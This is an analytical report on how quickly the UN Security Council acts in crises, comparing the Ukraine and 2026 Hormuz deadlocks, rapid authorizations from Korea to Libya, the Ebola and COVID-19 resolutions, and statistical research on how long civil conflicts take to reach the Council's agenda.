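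Planning for the strait continued outside the Council. Britain had hosted talks among 40 countries on 2 April about a coalition to reopen it, and France was exploring an international mission that would start only after the fighting subsided. On 7 May, Bahrain and the United States presented a new draft resolution calling on Iran to stop attacking and threatening ships, according to the United Nations' *Bahrain and US float Security Council resolution* (2026). The draft also covered mines, Iran's illegal tolls and UN efforts to set up a humanitarian corridor.

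The ceasefire did not hold. On 2 July the Council met in emergency session after new Iranian attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait, while Iran and the United States continued to trade strikes over the strait, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Bahrain's foreign minister flew to New York to demand action. Arab News' *Bahrain FM demands Security Council action after Iranian attacks* (2026) quotes his count of 808 attacks on his country since 28 February, 203 by ballistic missile and 605 by drone. The attacks had killed three civilians and wounded 465 people. The United States and Russia blamed each other for the escalation at the meeting. In September China and Russia vetoed another American draft on Iran, this time about monitoring sanctions. On 5 December, more than nine months after the first strikes, Qatar reported progress in talks between Washington and Tehran, according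 to Euronews' *Qatar reports progress in US-Iran talks at Doha Forum* (2026).

### Two kinds of deadlock

In both wars, the main draft resolution failed despite eleven votes in favor. In 2022, Russia was the attacker and vetoed the draft. In 2026, the United States had begun the war and wanted the resolution. Iran had no veto, but two permanent members that were rivals of the United States voted no for their own reasons. The United States could also have vetoed any order to stop its attacks, as Russia did in 2022. A permanent member at war can therefore reliably keep the Council from acting against it, but cannot count on the Council to act against its enemy.

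The sponsors of the Ukraine draft expected a veto and called a vote within two days to put Russia's isolation on record. Bahrain wanted its resolution to pass, so it spent 17 days revising it. The revisions weakened the text, and it still failed. A standing draft or faster instructions from capitals would not have helped in either case, because the decisive votes did not depend on how long members had to think.

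The alternatives to Council action differed more. When the Council failed to act over Ukraine, a large coalition of rich supporters agreed on what to do and could do it from their own territory, through their banks, export rules and arsenals. Reopening the strait required warships within range of Iranian missiles, and most governments that wanted it open were unwilling to send them during the fighting, so the Council's failure there left matters mostly to the two sides already at war.

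Guterres blamed such wars for the state of the Council in an interview in Doha on 5 December 2026. He said that Russia and the United States were both at war, or in a "semi-war", that these conflicts broke international law, and that this left the Council "in itself paralysed". He added that if the largest powers behaved this way, smaller countries in a dispute with a neighbour would see no reason to hold back. Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026) reports that he had been asked about the Council's failure to choose his successor. It was still voting on eight candidates, and his term was due to end on 31 December.

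Guterres's word "paralysed" fits the Council's handling of the two wars much better than it fits the Council's work as a whole. Since 2022 the Council has not adopted a single binding measure against Russia over Ukraine. In the Iran war it has condemned only Iran's attacks, which it did within eleven days in March 2026, and it has authorized no one to stop them. It has still acted on other matters. In November 2025 it lifted its sanctions on Syria's new president with Russian and American support, and when permanent members fought earlier wars, in Iraq and Syria among other places, it went on authorizing missions elsewhere. But the unfinished search for Guterres's successor suggests that the damage is spreading to business unrelated to either war.

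## The fastest authorizations: Korea, Kuwait, September 11, East Timor and Libya

At its quickest, the Council has condemned an invasion on the day it happened and imposed sanctions four days later. It authorized force over East Timor in 1999 eleven days after a ballot result set off mass violence, and over Libya in 2011 thirty days after the first protests. The day counts below are based on calendar dates and start from the event in the first column.

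| Crisis | First resolution after it began | Resolution permitting force | First military action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: North Korea invades, 25 June 1950 | 82, 25 June (day 0) | 83, 27 June (day 2), a recommendation | American fighters in combat, 27 June (day 2); first ground troops, 29 June (day 4) |
| Kuwait: Iraq invades, 2 August 1990 | 660, 2 August (day 0) | 665, 25 August (day 23), against ships only; 678, 29 November (day 119) | American aircraft reach Saudi Arabia, 7 August (day 5); bombing of Iraq, 17 January 1991 (day 168) |
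| Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | 1368, 12 September (day 1) | None for the strikes on Afghanistan | Strikes on Afghanistan, 7 October (day 26) |
| East Timor: ballot result, 4 September 1999 | 1264, 15 September (day 11) | 1264, the same resolution | Troops land, 20 September (day 16) |
| Libya: protests begin, 15 February 2011 | 1970, 26 February (day 11) | 1973, 17 March (day 30) | Air strikes, 19 March (day 32) |

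### Korea, 1950

North Korean troops crossed into the South at 4 a.m. on 25 June, according to the US Army historian William J. Webb. It was then 3 p.m. on 24 June in New York. The State Department's *The outbreak of hostilities in Korea* shows that the American ambassador's first telegram reached Washington at 9.26 that evening and that the Council adopted resolution 82 shortly before 6 p.m. the next day. The resolution came about 27 hours after the invasion, although both are dated 25 June.

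In *Resolution 82 (1950)*, the UN Security Council found a breach of the peace, called on North Korea to withdraw to the 38th parallel (the line dividing the two Koreas), and asked all UN members for "every assistance" in carrying out the resolution. Nine members voted in favour, Yugoslavia abstained, and the Soviet Union was absent. The Soviet delegate had boycotted the Council since January because the Nationalist government, which had lost mainland China to the Communists, still held China's seat.

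President Harry Truman approved full air and naval support for South Korean forces south of the parallel on the evening of 26 June, before the Council had passed a second resolution. *Korean Situation* (1950), the State Department's minutes of that meeting, shows that his advisers had a draft ready for the Council's session the next day. Dean Rusk, a State Department official, warned that the Soviet delegate might come back and veto it, and said the United States would still claim to be acting in support of the Charter. Truman agreed, and added that he rather wished the Soviets would veto it. He announced his orders on 27 June in a statement kept by the Truman Library (1950), citing the Council's request for assistance. This was a generous reading of resolution 82, which did not mention force.

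That night the Council adopted *Resolution 83 (1950)*, which recommended that members give South Korea the help it needed "to repel the armed attack". The Council had eleven members then, and the resolution received exactly the seven votes it needed to pass. Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India took no part because their governments had sent no instructions. One of the seven votes came from the Nationalist Chinese delegate. The Soviet government argued on 29 June that this vote was invalid and that the resolution therefore had no legal force, according to the UN Security Council's meeting record (1950) of early July.

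By then North Korean troops were entering Seoul. American fighters had already shot down several North Korean aircraft while covering the evacuation of foreigners, according to Appleman's *The United States and the United Nations React*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. The first American ground unit, 33 men with four anti-aircraft machine-gun mounts, reached an airfield south of the capital on 29 June. A force of about 500 infantry followed on 1 July, fought its first battle on 5 July and could assemble only half its men the next day. Although the United States had no plan for responding to such an invasion, it had four army divisions in Japan.

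The Council could act only because the Soviet Union was boycotting it. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and in September vetoed an American draft resolution on Korea.

### Kuwait, 1990

Around midnight in New York, a few hours after Iraqi troops entered Kuwait, the American and Kuwaiti ambassadors each asked for an urgent meeting. The Council adopted resolution 660 the same day by fourteen votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. It condemned the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally.

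On 6 August, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions through *Resolution 661 (1990)*, which obliged every state to stop nearly all trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait and to cut off funds to the Iraqi government, regardless of existing contracts. It exempted medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Cuba and Yemen abstained. American fighter aircraft landed in Saudi Arabia on 7 August, according to a timeline from the US Military Health System. They needed no resolution because the Saudi king had invited them.

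Iraqi tankers soon tested the embargo. In ADST's oral history *The 1991 Iraq War* (2015), Thomas Pickering, then the American ambassador to the UN, recalled that American commanders wanted to seize two of them whether or not the Council agreed. He told Washington that he could probably get a resolution in 24 hours without losing the ships, and that abandoning the Council might break up the coalition and lose its Arab members. Washington agreed to wait. Pickering also offered Yemen a compromise under which the tankers could stay in a Yemeni port while the sanctions lasted.

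Pickering is vague about when he made that promise. Resolution 665, which let navies stop and inspect ships, passed on 25 August. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that China had privately assured the United States that it would not use its veto. But the administration of President George H. W. Bush wanted a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote, so Pickering's staff spent late nights trying to turn China's promised abstention into a yes. The breakthrough came from Moscow. China voted in favour, and Yemen and Cuba abstained. The United States therefore spent some of those 23 days getting more votes than the Charter required.

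The resolution authorizing war took much longer, and governments negotiated it mostly outside New York. James Baker, the American secretary of state, asked officials for draft wording in October. He wanted a vote by November 30, because the Council's presidency would then pass from the United States to Yemen, which sided with Iraq. Baker (1995), in *All Necessary Means*, describes spending 18 days of a three-week period travelling to twelve countries. He insisted on dealing with leaders and foreign ministers because he thought UN ambassadors tended to act on their own. He writes that the work involved "cajoling, extracting, threatening, and occasionally buying votes".

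China was the permanent member most likely to object. Its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, told Baker that sanctions were starting to work and that talk of force was premature. Baker implied that a veto would seriously harm relations, according to Military Times' *Master Negotiator* (2021), an extract from a book about Baker. As an inducement, Washington also relaxed its limits on high-level contact, and Qian became the first senior Chinese official invited to Washington since the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China abstained. One American official complained that the administration had "hoped for more", the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Gives Iraq Until Jan. 15 to Leave Kuwait or Face War* (1990) reported.

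Baker also had to persuade the Soviet Union. He told the Soviet side that a resolution combined with a larger force would convince Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, that the coalition was willing to fight, according to a record in the National Security Archive. He had wanted the text to permit "all necessary means, including the use of force". In case the Soviets objected to mentioning force explicitly, one of his officials had checked that "all necessary means" was legally enough, and the final text used only that phrase.

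The Security Council adopted resolution 678 on 29 November 1990, a day before Baker's deadline, by twelve votes to two, with Cuba and Yemen against. The resolution gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, and the bombing began on 17 January.

The 119 days are a poor measure of how long the Council needed. The military build-up continued until mid-January, so an earlier vote would not have put an army in place any sooner. Once the capitals had agreed, the delegations in New York had a few days to check the wording, and the permanent members changed little. An earlier vote might also have failed. In mid-November the United States could count on at least seven of the nine votes it needed, and China and the Soviet Union were urging patience, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Presses for Soviet Support of U.N. Action*.

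### September 11, 2001

Hijackers flew the first airliner into the World Trade Center, a few miles from UN headquarters, at 8.46 a.m. on 11 September 2001. The Council met at noon the next day and unanimously adopted resolution 1368 before adjourning 42 minutes later. Members broke with custom and stood to vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, 'in Strongest Terms', Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001).

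The resolution declared the attacks a threat to international peace, recognized the right of self-defence in its preamble and expressed the Council's "readiness to take all necessary steps", but it did not authorize force. It did not name the attackers, and Kofi Annan, by then Secretary-General, condemned the planners "whoever they may be". The members affirmed a right to self-defence before they knew who the attacker was or where any response would take place.

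On 28 September, 17 days after the attacks, the Council adopted an American draft as *Resolution 1373 (2001)*. Acting under Chapter VII, it required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and report their progress to a new committee within 90 days. Council sanctions usually concern one country or conflict, but these duties applied everywhere and had no end date, much like a law.

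The United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October and told the Council that they were acting in self-defence under Article 51. The Council first authorized a force there on 20 December, 100 days after the September 11 attacks, to help the new Afghan authorities secure Kabul.

### East Timor, 1999, and Libya, 2011

Indonesia had occupied East Timor since 1975. On 4 September 1999, the UN announced that 78.5 per cent of voters had chosen independence in a ballot held five days earlier. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed independence supporters, burned much of the territory and drove most people from their homes. Indonesia was responsible for security under its agreement with the UN, and it at first refused to admit foreign troops.

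No government was willing to fight the Indonesian army to enter East Timor, so an international force needed Indonesia's consent. The Council sent five ambassadors to Jakarta and to Dili, East Timor's capital. The United States cut its military ties with Indonesia, which also depended on international loans after the Asian financial crisis. On 12 September President B. J. Habibie accepted an international force. Three days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1264, which authorized a multinational force to take "all necessary measures" to restore security.

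Australia led the force and landed its first troops on 20 September. It had announced in March that it was raising the readiness of a second brigade, and its base at Darwin is only about 700 kilometres from Dili. The Council created the UN's own mission on 25 October in resolution 1272, but its peacekeepers did not take over from the Australian-led force until late February, about four months later.

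The eleven-day decision time also depends on counting from the ballot result. Militias had been attacking independence supporters for months, and on 6 April they killed dozens of people sheltering at a church in Liquiçá. Resolution 1264 came 162 days after that massacre.

In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi's security forces fired on protesters within days of the first demonstration in Benghazi on 15 February 2011. On 26 February the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze assets, banned travel by Gaddafi's inner circle and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. Libya's diplomats in New York helped get the resolution adopted. The deputy ambassador had broken with Gaddafi on 21 February, and a letter from the ambassador supporting the measures helped win over members who were hesitant about the referral.

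France and Britain also wanted a no-fly zone, but the United States doubted that it would stop ground forces. On 12 March the Arab League asked the Council to impose one. Gaddafi's army was advancing on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and within days Washington decided to seek a broader mandate that would also allow strikes on troops. Resolution 1973 passed on 17 March by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The count was the same as for France's Operation Turquoise in Rwanda, and the resolution would have failed with two fewer votes in favour. French aircraft struck Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi two days later, and the dispute over the campaign that followed hardened positions in later votes on Syria.

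### What the quick cases shared

No permanent member blocked the Council's vote in any of the five crises, but the reasons differed. In 1950 the Soviet Union, the likely opponent, had walked out. In 1990 it valued good relations with the West more than protecting Iraq, a long-standing customer for its weapons, and China wanted to end its isolation. On 12 September 2001 every member sympathized with the United States, and Russia and China had their own reasons to favour action against terrorism. China, which normally defends state sovereignty, could support the East Timor force because Indonesia had agreed to it. By March 2011 Gaddafi had few allies left, even among Arab governments.

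In each crisis, a powerful state also wanted to act and had forces close by. American divisions were in Japan in 1950, Australian troops were training in Darwin in 1999, and British and French aircraft could reach Libya from Europe in 2011. Kuwait was further from American bases, and building up an army there took five months. No such state offered to act in Rwanda until France volunteered in June 1994.

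Knowing who was responsible seems to have mattered less. North Korea and Iraq were clearly the attackers because they had sent armies across a border, but the members supported the United States in 2001 before anyone had established who was behind the attacks. Russia's responsibility for invading Ukraine was at least as clear as Iraq's for invading Kuwait. That clarity won votes for a draft resolution, but Russia, as a permanent member, vetoed it.

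The same is true of regional support. South Korea and Kuwait had asked for help, Indonesia consented, and the Arab League's request made it much harder for Russia and China to veto the Libya resolution. But both countries vetoed the Arab League's plan for Syria in 2012 and a draft supported by the Gulf states on Hormuz in 2026. The African Union had rejected foreign military intervention in Libya a week before the vote, but Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa all voted for resolution 1973. Regional backing probably helps most with members that have doubts but little at stake.

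### Who set the pace

Much of the speed came from governments that had already decided to act. This is clearly true of Korea, where Truman ordered air and naval support a day before the Council's recommendation and his advisers had agreed to go ahead even if the resolution was vetoed. The United States would also have attacked Afghanistan without resolution 1368.

Kuwait is less clear. Resolution 661 had affirmed the right of collective self-defence, so the coalition had a legal argument for fighting without resolution 678. But Pickering thought the Council's approval was holding the coalition together, and Baker wanted a large majority partly to stop Saddam from portraying the war as an American and Israeli vendetta. Without the vote, the United States might still have gone to war, though probably with fewer allies and more opposition at home.

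The Council's vote mattered more in East Timor and Libya. Australia would not send troops without both Indonesia's consent and a UN mandate, and the Arab League had addressed its request to the Council. The United States probably would not have joined strikes on Libya by 19 March if the resolution had failed. In both cases, armed forces were waiting for permission and acted within days of the vote. The Council took only three days to authorize the East Timor force once Indonesia had agreed, and five days to authorize the Libya campaign after the Arab League's request. Most of the earlier delay was in Jakarta and Washington.

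The Council contributed most clearly to speed by issuing binding orders. Within four days of the invasion of Kuwait, it ordered every state to stop nearly all trade with Iraq, in resolution 661. It took 17 days after the September 11 attacks to impose counter-terrorism duties on every government, and 11 days to impose an arms embargo on Libya. Enforcing these orders was harder. Iraqi tankers kept sailing after resolution 661, and the Council took another 19 days to let navies stop them.

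## Ebola and COVID-19: emergencies without an aggressor

The Council usually responds to a crisis by telling a government or an armed group to stop what it is doing. In an epidemic, there is nobody to tell. In that respect, an epidemic is more like an accident with a dangerous technology, such as an AI system, than like an invasion. At its first meeting on the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, in September 2014, the Council unanimously declared the outbreak a threat to peace. In 2020, it took 100 days to endorse the Secretary-General's appeal for a ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic. China and the United States spent most of that time arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency.

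### Ebola: a late alarm and an easy vote

*Understanding Ebola* traces the epidemic to an 18-month-old boy who fell ill in the Guinean village of Meliandou in December 2013. On 24 January 2014 the head of the local health post reported five cases of severe, rapidly fatal diarrhoea, which investigators took for cholera. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert on 13 March, a French laboratory confirmed Ebola the next day, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March, reporting 49 cases and 29 deaths.

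WHO did not declare a "public health emergency of international concern", its formal alarm, until 8 August, 138 days later. *Learning from Ebola Virus* blames an interest that the affected governments shared with WHO's local representatives. The governments feared travel and trade restrictions, so for months they sent WHO misleadingly low case numbers and said the outbreak was under control. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), made up of independent experts appointed by WHO, called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable".

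The head of the UN's West Africa office had raised Ebola in a briefing to the Council in July, before the declaration. On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to ask for a coordinated international response. Four days later the president of Médecins Sans Frontières said that only a military mobilization would bring the outbreak under control. *The political economy of expedience* describes this statement as uncharacteristic of the charity.

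The United States proposed a resolution, and the Council adopted it on 18 September, 41 days after WHO's declaration and 179 days after WHO's first announcement. By then Ebola had infected more than 5,500 people, and cases were doubling every three weeks. According to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said 130 countries had co-sponsored the text, the most in the Council's history. Scrip's *Ebola* puts the number of co-sponsors at 134.

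In resolution 2177 the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. This allowed it to use Chapter VII, but it ordered no one to act, and the only thing it "decided" was to keep the matter on its agenda. It called on states to lift travel and border restrictions and to send field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff. It also asked airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region, and encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis, isolation and public education.

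Stronger wording might have helped with travel restrictions. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for. These measures broke the International Health Regulations, which were already binding, and the bans made it harder to fly in doctors and supplies. The Council could have ordered states to lift the bans, much as it had ordered every state in 2001 to criminalize the financing of terrorism.

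### What arrived in West Africa

The two most visible commitments did not depend on the vote. President Obama had already announced he would send 3,000 troops. Ban told the meeting he had decided to set up a UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, and he did so the next day with the General Assembly's support. The Council probably helped most by giving governments an occasion to pledge. Many of the roughly 45 speakers at the five-hour meeting announced contributions. Britain was paying for hundreds of beds in Sierra Leone, Cuba was sending a medical brigade, and Malaysia had prepared 20.9 million rubber gloves.

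About 2,500 international staff eventually went to the region, and 58 foreign medical teams took part, according to *An innovative and integrated model for global outbreak response and research*. In Liberia, much of the help came after the epidemic had peaked. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) reports that treatment beds already outnumbered new cases by late September and that infections peaked in early October. Liberia and its partners had planned 27 treatment units with more than 2,000 beds. They built 25, but three never opened and many others stood half empty.

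Resolution 2177 is therefore unlikely to have caused the epidemic's decline in Liberia, since infections began to fall within about three weeks of the vote. Nyenswah and colleagues, several of whom ran the Liberian response, credit the government's leadership, foreign help that had begun in the summer, teams that buried the dead safely, and ordinary Liberians, who stopped touching one another and washed their hands in chlorinated water. Those who arrived later were still needed. By December Liberia had ten laboratories able to test for Ebola, up from one in July, and field teams were tracking down the last clusters in remote villages.

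The Panel thought that some highly visible action had become essential by September, and that Ban's mission had attracted political and financial support. But it thought the mission had coordinated the work in the affected countries less well, and it advised against creating another one in a future health crisis.

### COVID-19: the quarrel over two names

In 2020 WHO acted faster than it had on Ebola, but the Council acted more slowly. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a month after the first public reports from Wuhan, China, and described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March. On 18 March Estonia, an elected member of the Council, proposed a press statement. China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic had anything to do with international peace and security, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020). UN headquarters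 had closed on 16 March, and Council members spent the rest of the month working out how to meet by video.

On 23 March António Guterres called for an immediate global ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. Ten days later the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the pandemic, with 188 co-sponsors. The Council first discussed the pandemic on 9 April, in a closed videoconference that nine of its elected members had requested. Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security* (2020) records that Guterres told the Council the pandemic could stall peace processes, delay elections and help terrorist groups. Members agreed only on a few lines for the press.

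By then France was negotiating one draft among the permanent members, and Tunisia another among the elected members. Both drafts supported the ceasefire. The French draft stalled because the United States wanted it to link the virus explicitly to China, at first by calling it the "Wuhan virus". China would not accept any criticism of how it had handled the outbreak. The elected members were arguing about sanctions. South Africa wanted governments to ease them during the pandemic, but the Europeans knew the United States would refuse to discuss them. By the middle of April France had persuaded both China and the United States to call the virus COVID-19.

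A second dispute had started by the time France and Tunisia merged their drafts. On 14 April President Trump suspended American funding for WHO, which he accused of mishandling the pandemic. The United States then opposed any mention of WHO in the resolution, although the Council had named the agency in earlier resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola. China insisted on one. The United States offered to drop all its other requests, including language on "transparency" evidently aimed at China, if the resolution left WHO out.

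On 7 May France and Tunisia proposed a compromise that referred only to the UN system's "specialized health agencies". They put it under a silence procedure, believing that the United States would accept it, but the United States objected the next day. International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) reports that American diplomats in New York had been ready to accept the compromise, but Washington overruled them.

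An American official quoted by The Express Tribune said the Council should either just support a ceasefire or fully address governments' duty to be transparent. Estonia and Germany then drafted a shorter text on the ceasefire alone. It won little support, perhaps because China and at least six other members wanted the resolution to mention WHO. Other members, as well as the United States, were therefore willing to let the ceasefire wait.

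A new draft in June resolved the dispute by referring to WHO only indirectly. It noted that the Council had "considered" the General Assembly's resolution of 2 April, which praised WHO's role. Russia raised a late objection over sanctions but proposed no amendment. On 1 July all fifteen members approved the text as resolution 2532 in a written vote. This was 153 days after WHO's emergency declaration, 100 days after Guterres's appeal, and almost ten weeks after France and Tunisia presented their joint draft. Most of those ten weeks were spent on the wording about WHO. Germany's ambassador called the vote "a very strong signal of unity", UN News (2020) reported.

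Some members had wanted to force a vote in early May to see whether China or the United States would really use its veto, but France and Tunisia declined. Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, argues that they had no reason to fear a veto, because it does not apply to recommendations. The Council's practice contradicts him, since China and Russia vetoed the Hormuz draft of April 2026 even though it only encouraged states to act.

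### Did resolution 2532 stop any fighting?

The Council demanded an immediate end to hostilities in all the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days everywhere, but it set no penalty for parties that kept fighting. It exempted operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other groups on its terrorism list. The exemption allowed the United States and Russia to agree, because they had worried that a ceasefire would restrict their forces in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

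A month later International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, judged the resolution's practical effects "all but nil". It found one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army (ELN), that had cited the resolution when offering a truce, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. That autumn Armenia and Azerbaijan fought their worst war over Nagorno-Karabakh since 1994.

Wise, Badanjak and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Pauses*, counted 25 ceasefires in 17 countries between March 2020 and March 2021. Only 12 mentioned COVID-19. Six were agreements between opposing sides, and the rest were one-sided declarations, in which the declaring side often reserved the right to shoot back. Some would have happened anyway, such as the truces for Eid in Afghanistan. The researchers think the resolution briefly revived interest in the Secretary-General's appeal, but new ceasefires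 became rarer over the summer. They caution that nobody had counted such informal truces in earlier years, so no one can tell whether 2020 had more than usual.

An earlier resolution might have had more ceasefires to support. Armed groups in about a dozen countries had responded favourably to Guterres's appeal by early April, but several pauses ended while the Council was negotiating. The Philippine government let its ceasefire with communist rebels lapse in mid-April, and the ELN's expired at the end of the month. But these pauses were already weak. *Call Unanswered* (2020), by ACLED, an organization that records political violence, examined 43 countries with substantial fighting that year and found that any party had welcomed the appeal or declared a ceasefire in only ten. In the Philippines, fighting had passed its earlier level by late April, and in Libya it rose after both sides welcomed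 the idea of a truce.

The pandemic did not bring a general lull in fighting that the Council could have prolonged. Mehrl and Thurner (2021), in *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*, compared weekly battle counts up to the end of April 2020 in countries that the virus reached at different times. They found no overall change after a country's first case. In the Middle East, lockdowns were followed by about 20 more battles a week per country. The data end before resolution 2532, so they cannot show its effect. But they suggest that most armed groups were following their own military interests, which a vote in April would probably not have changed much.

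### Why Ebola was easier

| | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August (day 0) | 30 January (day 0) |
| Council's first meeting or videoconference on it | 18 September (day 41) | 9 April (day 70), closed |
| Resolution | 2177, 18 September (day 41) | 2532, 1 July (day 153) |
| Sponsors of the draft | United States | France and Tunisia |
| The Council's finding | A threat to peace and security | "Likely to endanger" peace and security |
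| Main request | Medical aid and open borders | Ceasefires and a 90-day pause |

No Council member blamed another for Ebola. The outbreak began in a poor country whose government was asking for help, and most of the later criticism fell on WHO. China and the United States, both permanent members, worked together to fight it. COVID-19 began in China, and the United States wanted the Council to record that. By 2020 each government saw a chance to embarrass the other. A diplomat told International Crisis Group that the whole negotiation had been "trivial", since both governments cared more about scoring points than about the resolution.

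Neither resolution required much of the permanent members. The 2014 resolution let them choose what to give. The 2020 resolution exempted counter-terrorism, which protected the military operations that mattered most to them, and it left out the language on transparency that might have embarrassed China. By May the draft required almost nothing of China or the United States, yet they still took weeks to agree on it. An undemanding draft is evidently not enough when two permanent members are quarrelling over who caused the emergency.

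Besides rivalry among the permanent members, the two emergencies differed in scale and leadership. Ebola was concentrated in three countries, the UN already had peacekeepers in Liberia, and the United States was willing to organize much of the response. COVID-19 was on every inhabited continent by March, and neither Washington nor Beijing offered to lead. International Crisis Group doubts that the Council had many useful tools against a disease on that scale. If the permanent members had been on better terms, they might therefore have passed a resolution sooner, but with little more effect.

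### Was the Council the right body?

Several governments thought the Council was the wrong place for health emergencies. At the Ebola meeting, Colombia said the crisis was not strictly a security matter and wanted the General Assembly to decide which body should handle it. Pavone summarizes the views of scholars who worry that the Council will duplicate WHO's work and would rather leave health to the Assembly or the UN's Economic and Social Council. The Council's special power is coercion, which doesn't work on a virus. Involving the Council also brings a technical problem to the only UN body where five governments have a veto. In 2020, the Assembly acted on COVID-19 almost three months before the Council did.

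Supporters of a role for the Council answer that epidemics and wars make each other worse. Pobjie (2021) argues that the Council's mandate comes from its general responsibility for international peace and security under Article 24, which covers more than the "threats to the peace" that allow it to act under Chapter VII. On that reading, it may deal with a pandemic without treating it as an act of war. Pavone suggests that WHO and the Assembly manage the disease while the Council deals with its effects in conflict zones.

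The Council has sometimes worked this way. Its first resolution on a disease, resolution 1308 of July 2000, dealt largely with the risk that HIV/AIDS posed to peacekeepers. In October 2018, during an Ebola outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Council called on armed groups to stop fighting and demanded safe access for medical teams. Its reason, quoted in Security Council Report's *International Peace and Security, and Pandemics* (2020), was that insecurity was "severely hampering the response efforts". UN peacekeepers were already there to help health workers reach dangerous areas.

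The division of labour is persuasive for outbreaks like that one, where armed men were keeping doctors away from patients. It is less persuasive for resolution 2177, which was mostly an appeal for medical aid that the Assembly could have made just as well. The main argument for using the Council in 2014 was that its meetings attract foreign ministers and money. Sponsors cannot count on using the Council for other technical dangers, either. In July 2020, weeks after resolution 2532, Germany dropped a draft on climate and security because the United States had promised to veto it.

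## How long decisions and deployments take across the record

Every crisis described so far reached the Security Council, most within weeks, but most civil conflicts never do. When the Council does send peacekeepers to a civil conflict, most of the force usually takes months to arrive. Political scientists have measured the wait for a first meeting and the wait for troops in some detail, but they have measured the stage between them less well.

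### From the first deaths to the first meeting

*Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) covers 276 episodes of fighting in 145 civil conflicts. Fighting that flares up again after dying down counts as a new episode. The paper measures agenda time, which runs from when a conflict passes 25 deaths a year, or from 1 January 1990 if it had already done so, to the Council's first formal meeting on the conflict.

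Just under 30 per cent of the episodes reached the agenda. The average wait was just over three years. The Council took up many conflicts almost at once, but Uganda's took more than ten years to reach the agenda and the war between north and south Sudan took about twenty. The average is too low because it counts episodes still waiting on 1 January 2017, when Binder and Golub stopped counting, as if they had reached the agenda that day.

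In the other 70 per cent or so of episodes, the Council had not met by the time the fighting ended, fell below 25 deaths a year or was still going on when the count stopped. Statisticians call these cases right-censored because they know how long each conflict went without a meeting, but not when, or whether, one would have come. Leaving them out would make the Council look too quick, because only the conflicts it took up would remain. Survival analysis includes each case for as long as it was observed without a meeting, then removes it.

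The method estimates a "hazard", the chance that a conflict not yet on the agenda will reach it on a given day. If that chance is one in 1,000 and stays the same each day, the expected wait is 1,000 days. Cutting the hazard by 80 per cent makes the chance one in 5,000 and the expected wait 5,000 days. The table gives Binder and Golub's main estimates. In it, "more" and "wider" mean an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies.

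| Characteristic of the conflict or the Council | Change in the daily chance of reaching the agenda |
|---|---|
| 212 more civilian deaths | up about 67% |
| 256,000 more refugees | no clear change for a few weeks; up 30–40% after three months |
| Two or more permanent members allied with the country | down about 70% |
| A permanent member borders the country | down 80% |
| More arms from permanent members | down 89% |
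| More trade with permanent members | no change in the first week; down 78% after a month and 94% after a year |
| Four or more elected members allied with the country | up 214% |
| An elected member borders the country | down 40% |
| Wider disagreement among permanent members | down by a third or more in the first weeks, fading within about three months |
| Wider disagreement among elected members | down about 35% |

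Permanent members cannot veto an agenda item, yet conflicts in countries close to them took much longer to reach the agenda. Binder and Golub conclude that these governments try to keep the UN out of their spheres of influence. Elected members seem to do the same with neighbours and trading partners, as India does with Kashmir, although the result for neighbours was weaker in some of the checks. Conflicts involving elected members' allies reached the agenda sooner, perhaps because those members wanted others to share the burden. Civilian deaths also brought a conflict to the agenda sooner, but battle deaths made no significant difference.

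These are correlations, and the percentages cannot be added together. Alliances, borders, arms sales and trade overlap, so Binder and Golub tested them in separate models. A government that buys many weapons from a permanent member may also be strong enough to discourage outsiders from raising its war at the Council. Still, the pattern fits Libya and Syria in 2011, where protests began a month apart. The Council held a formal meeting on Libya within 11 days, when Gaddafi had few allies left. It took 43 days to hold one on Syria, which Russia was protecting.

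### From the agenda to a resolution

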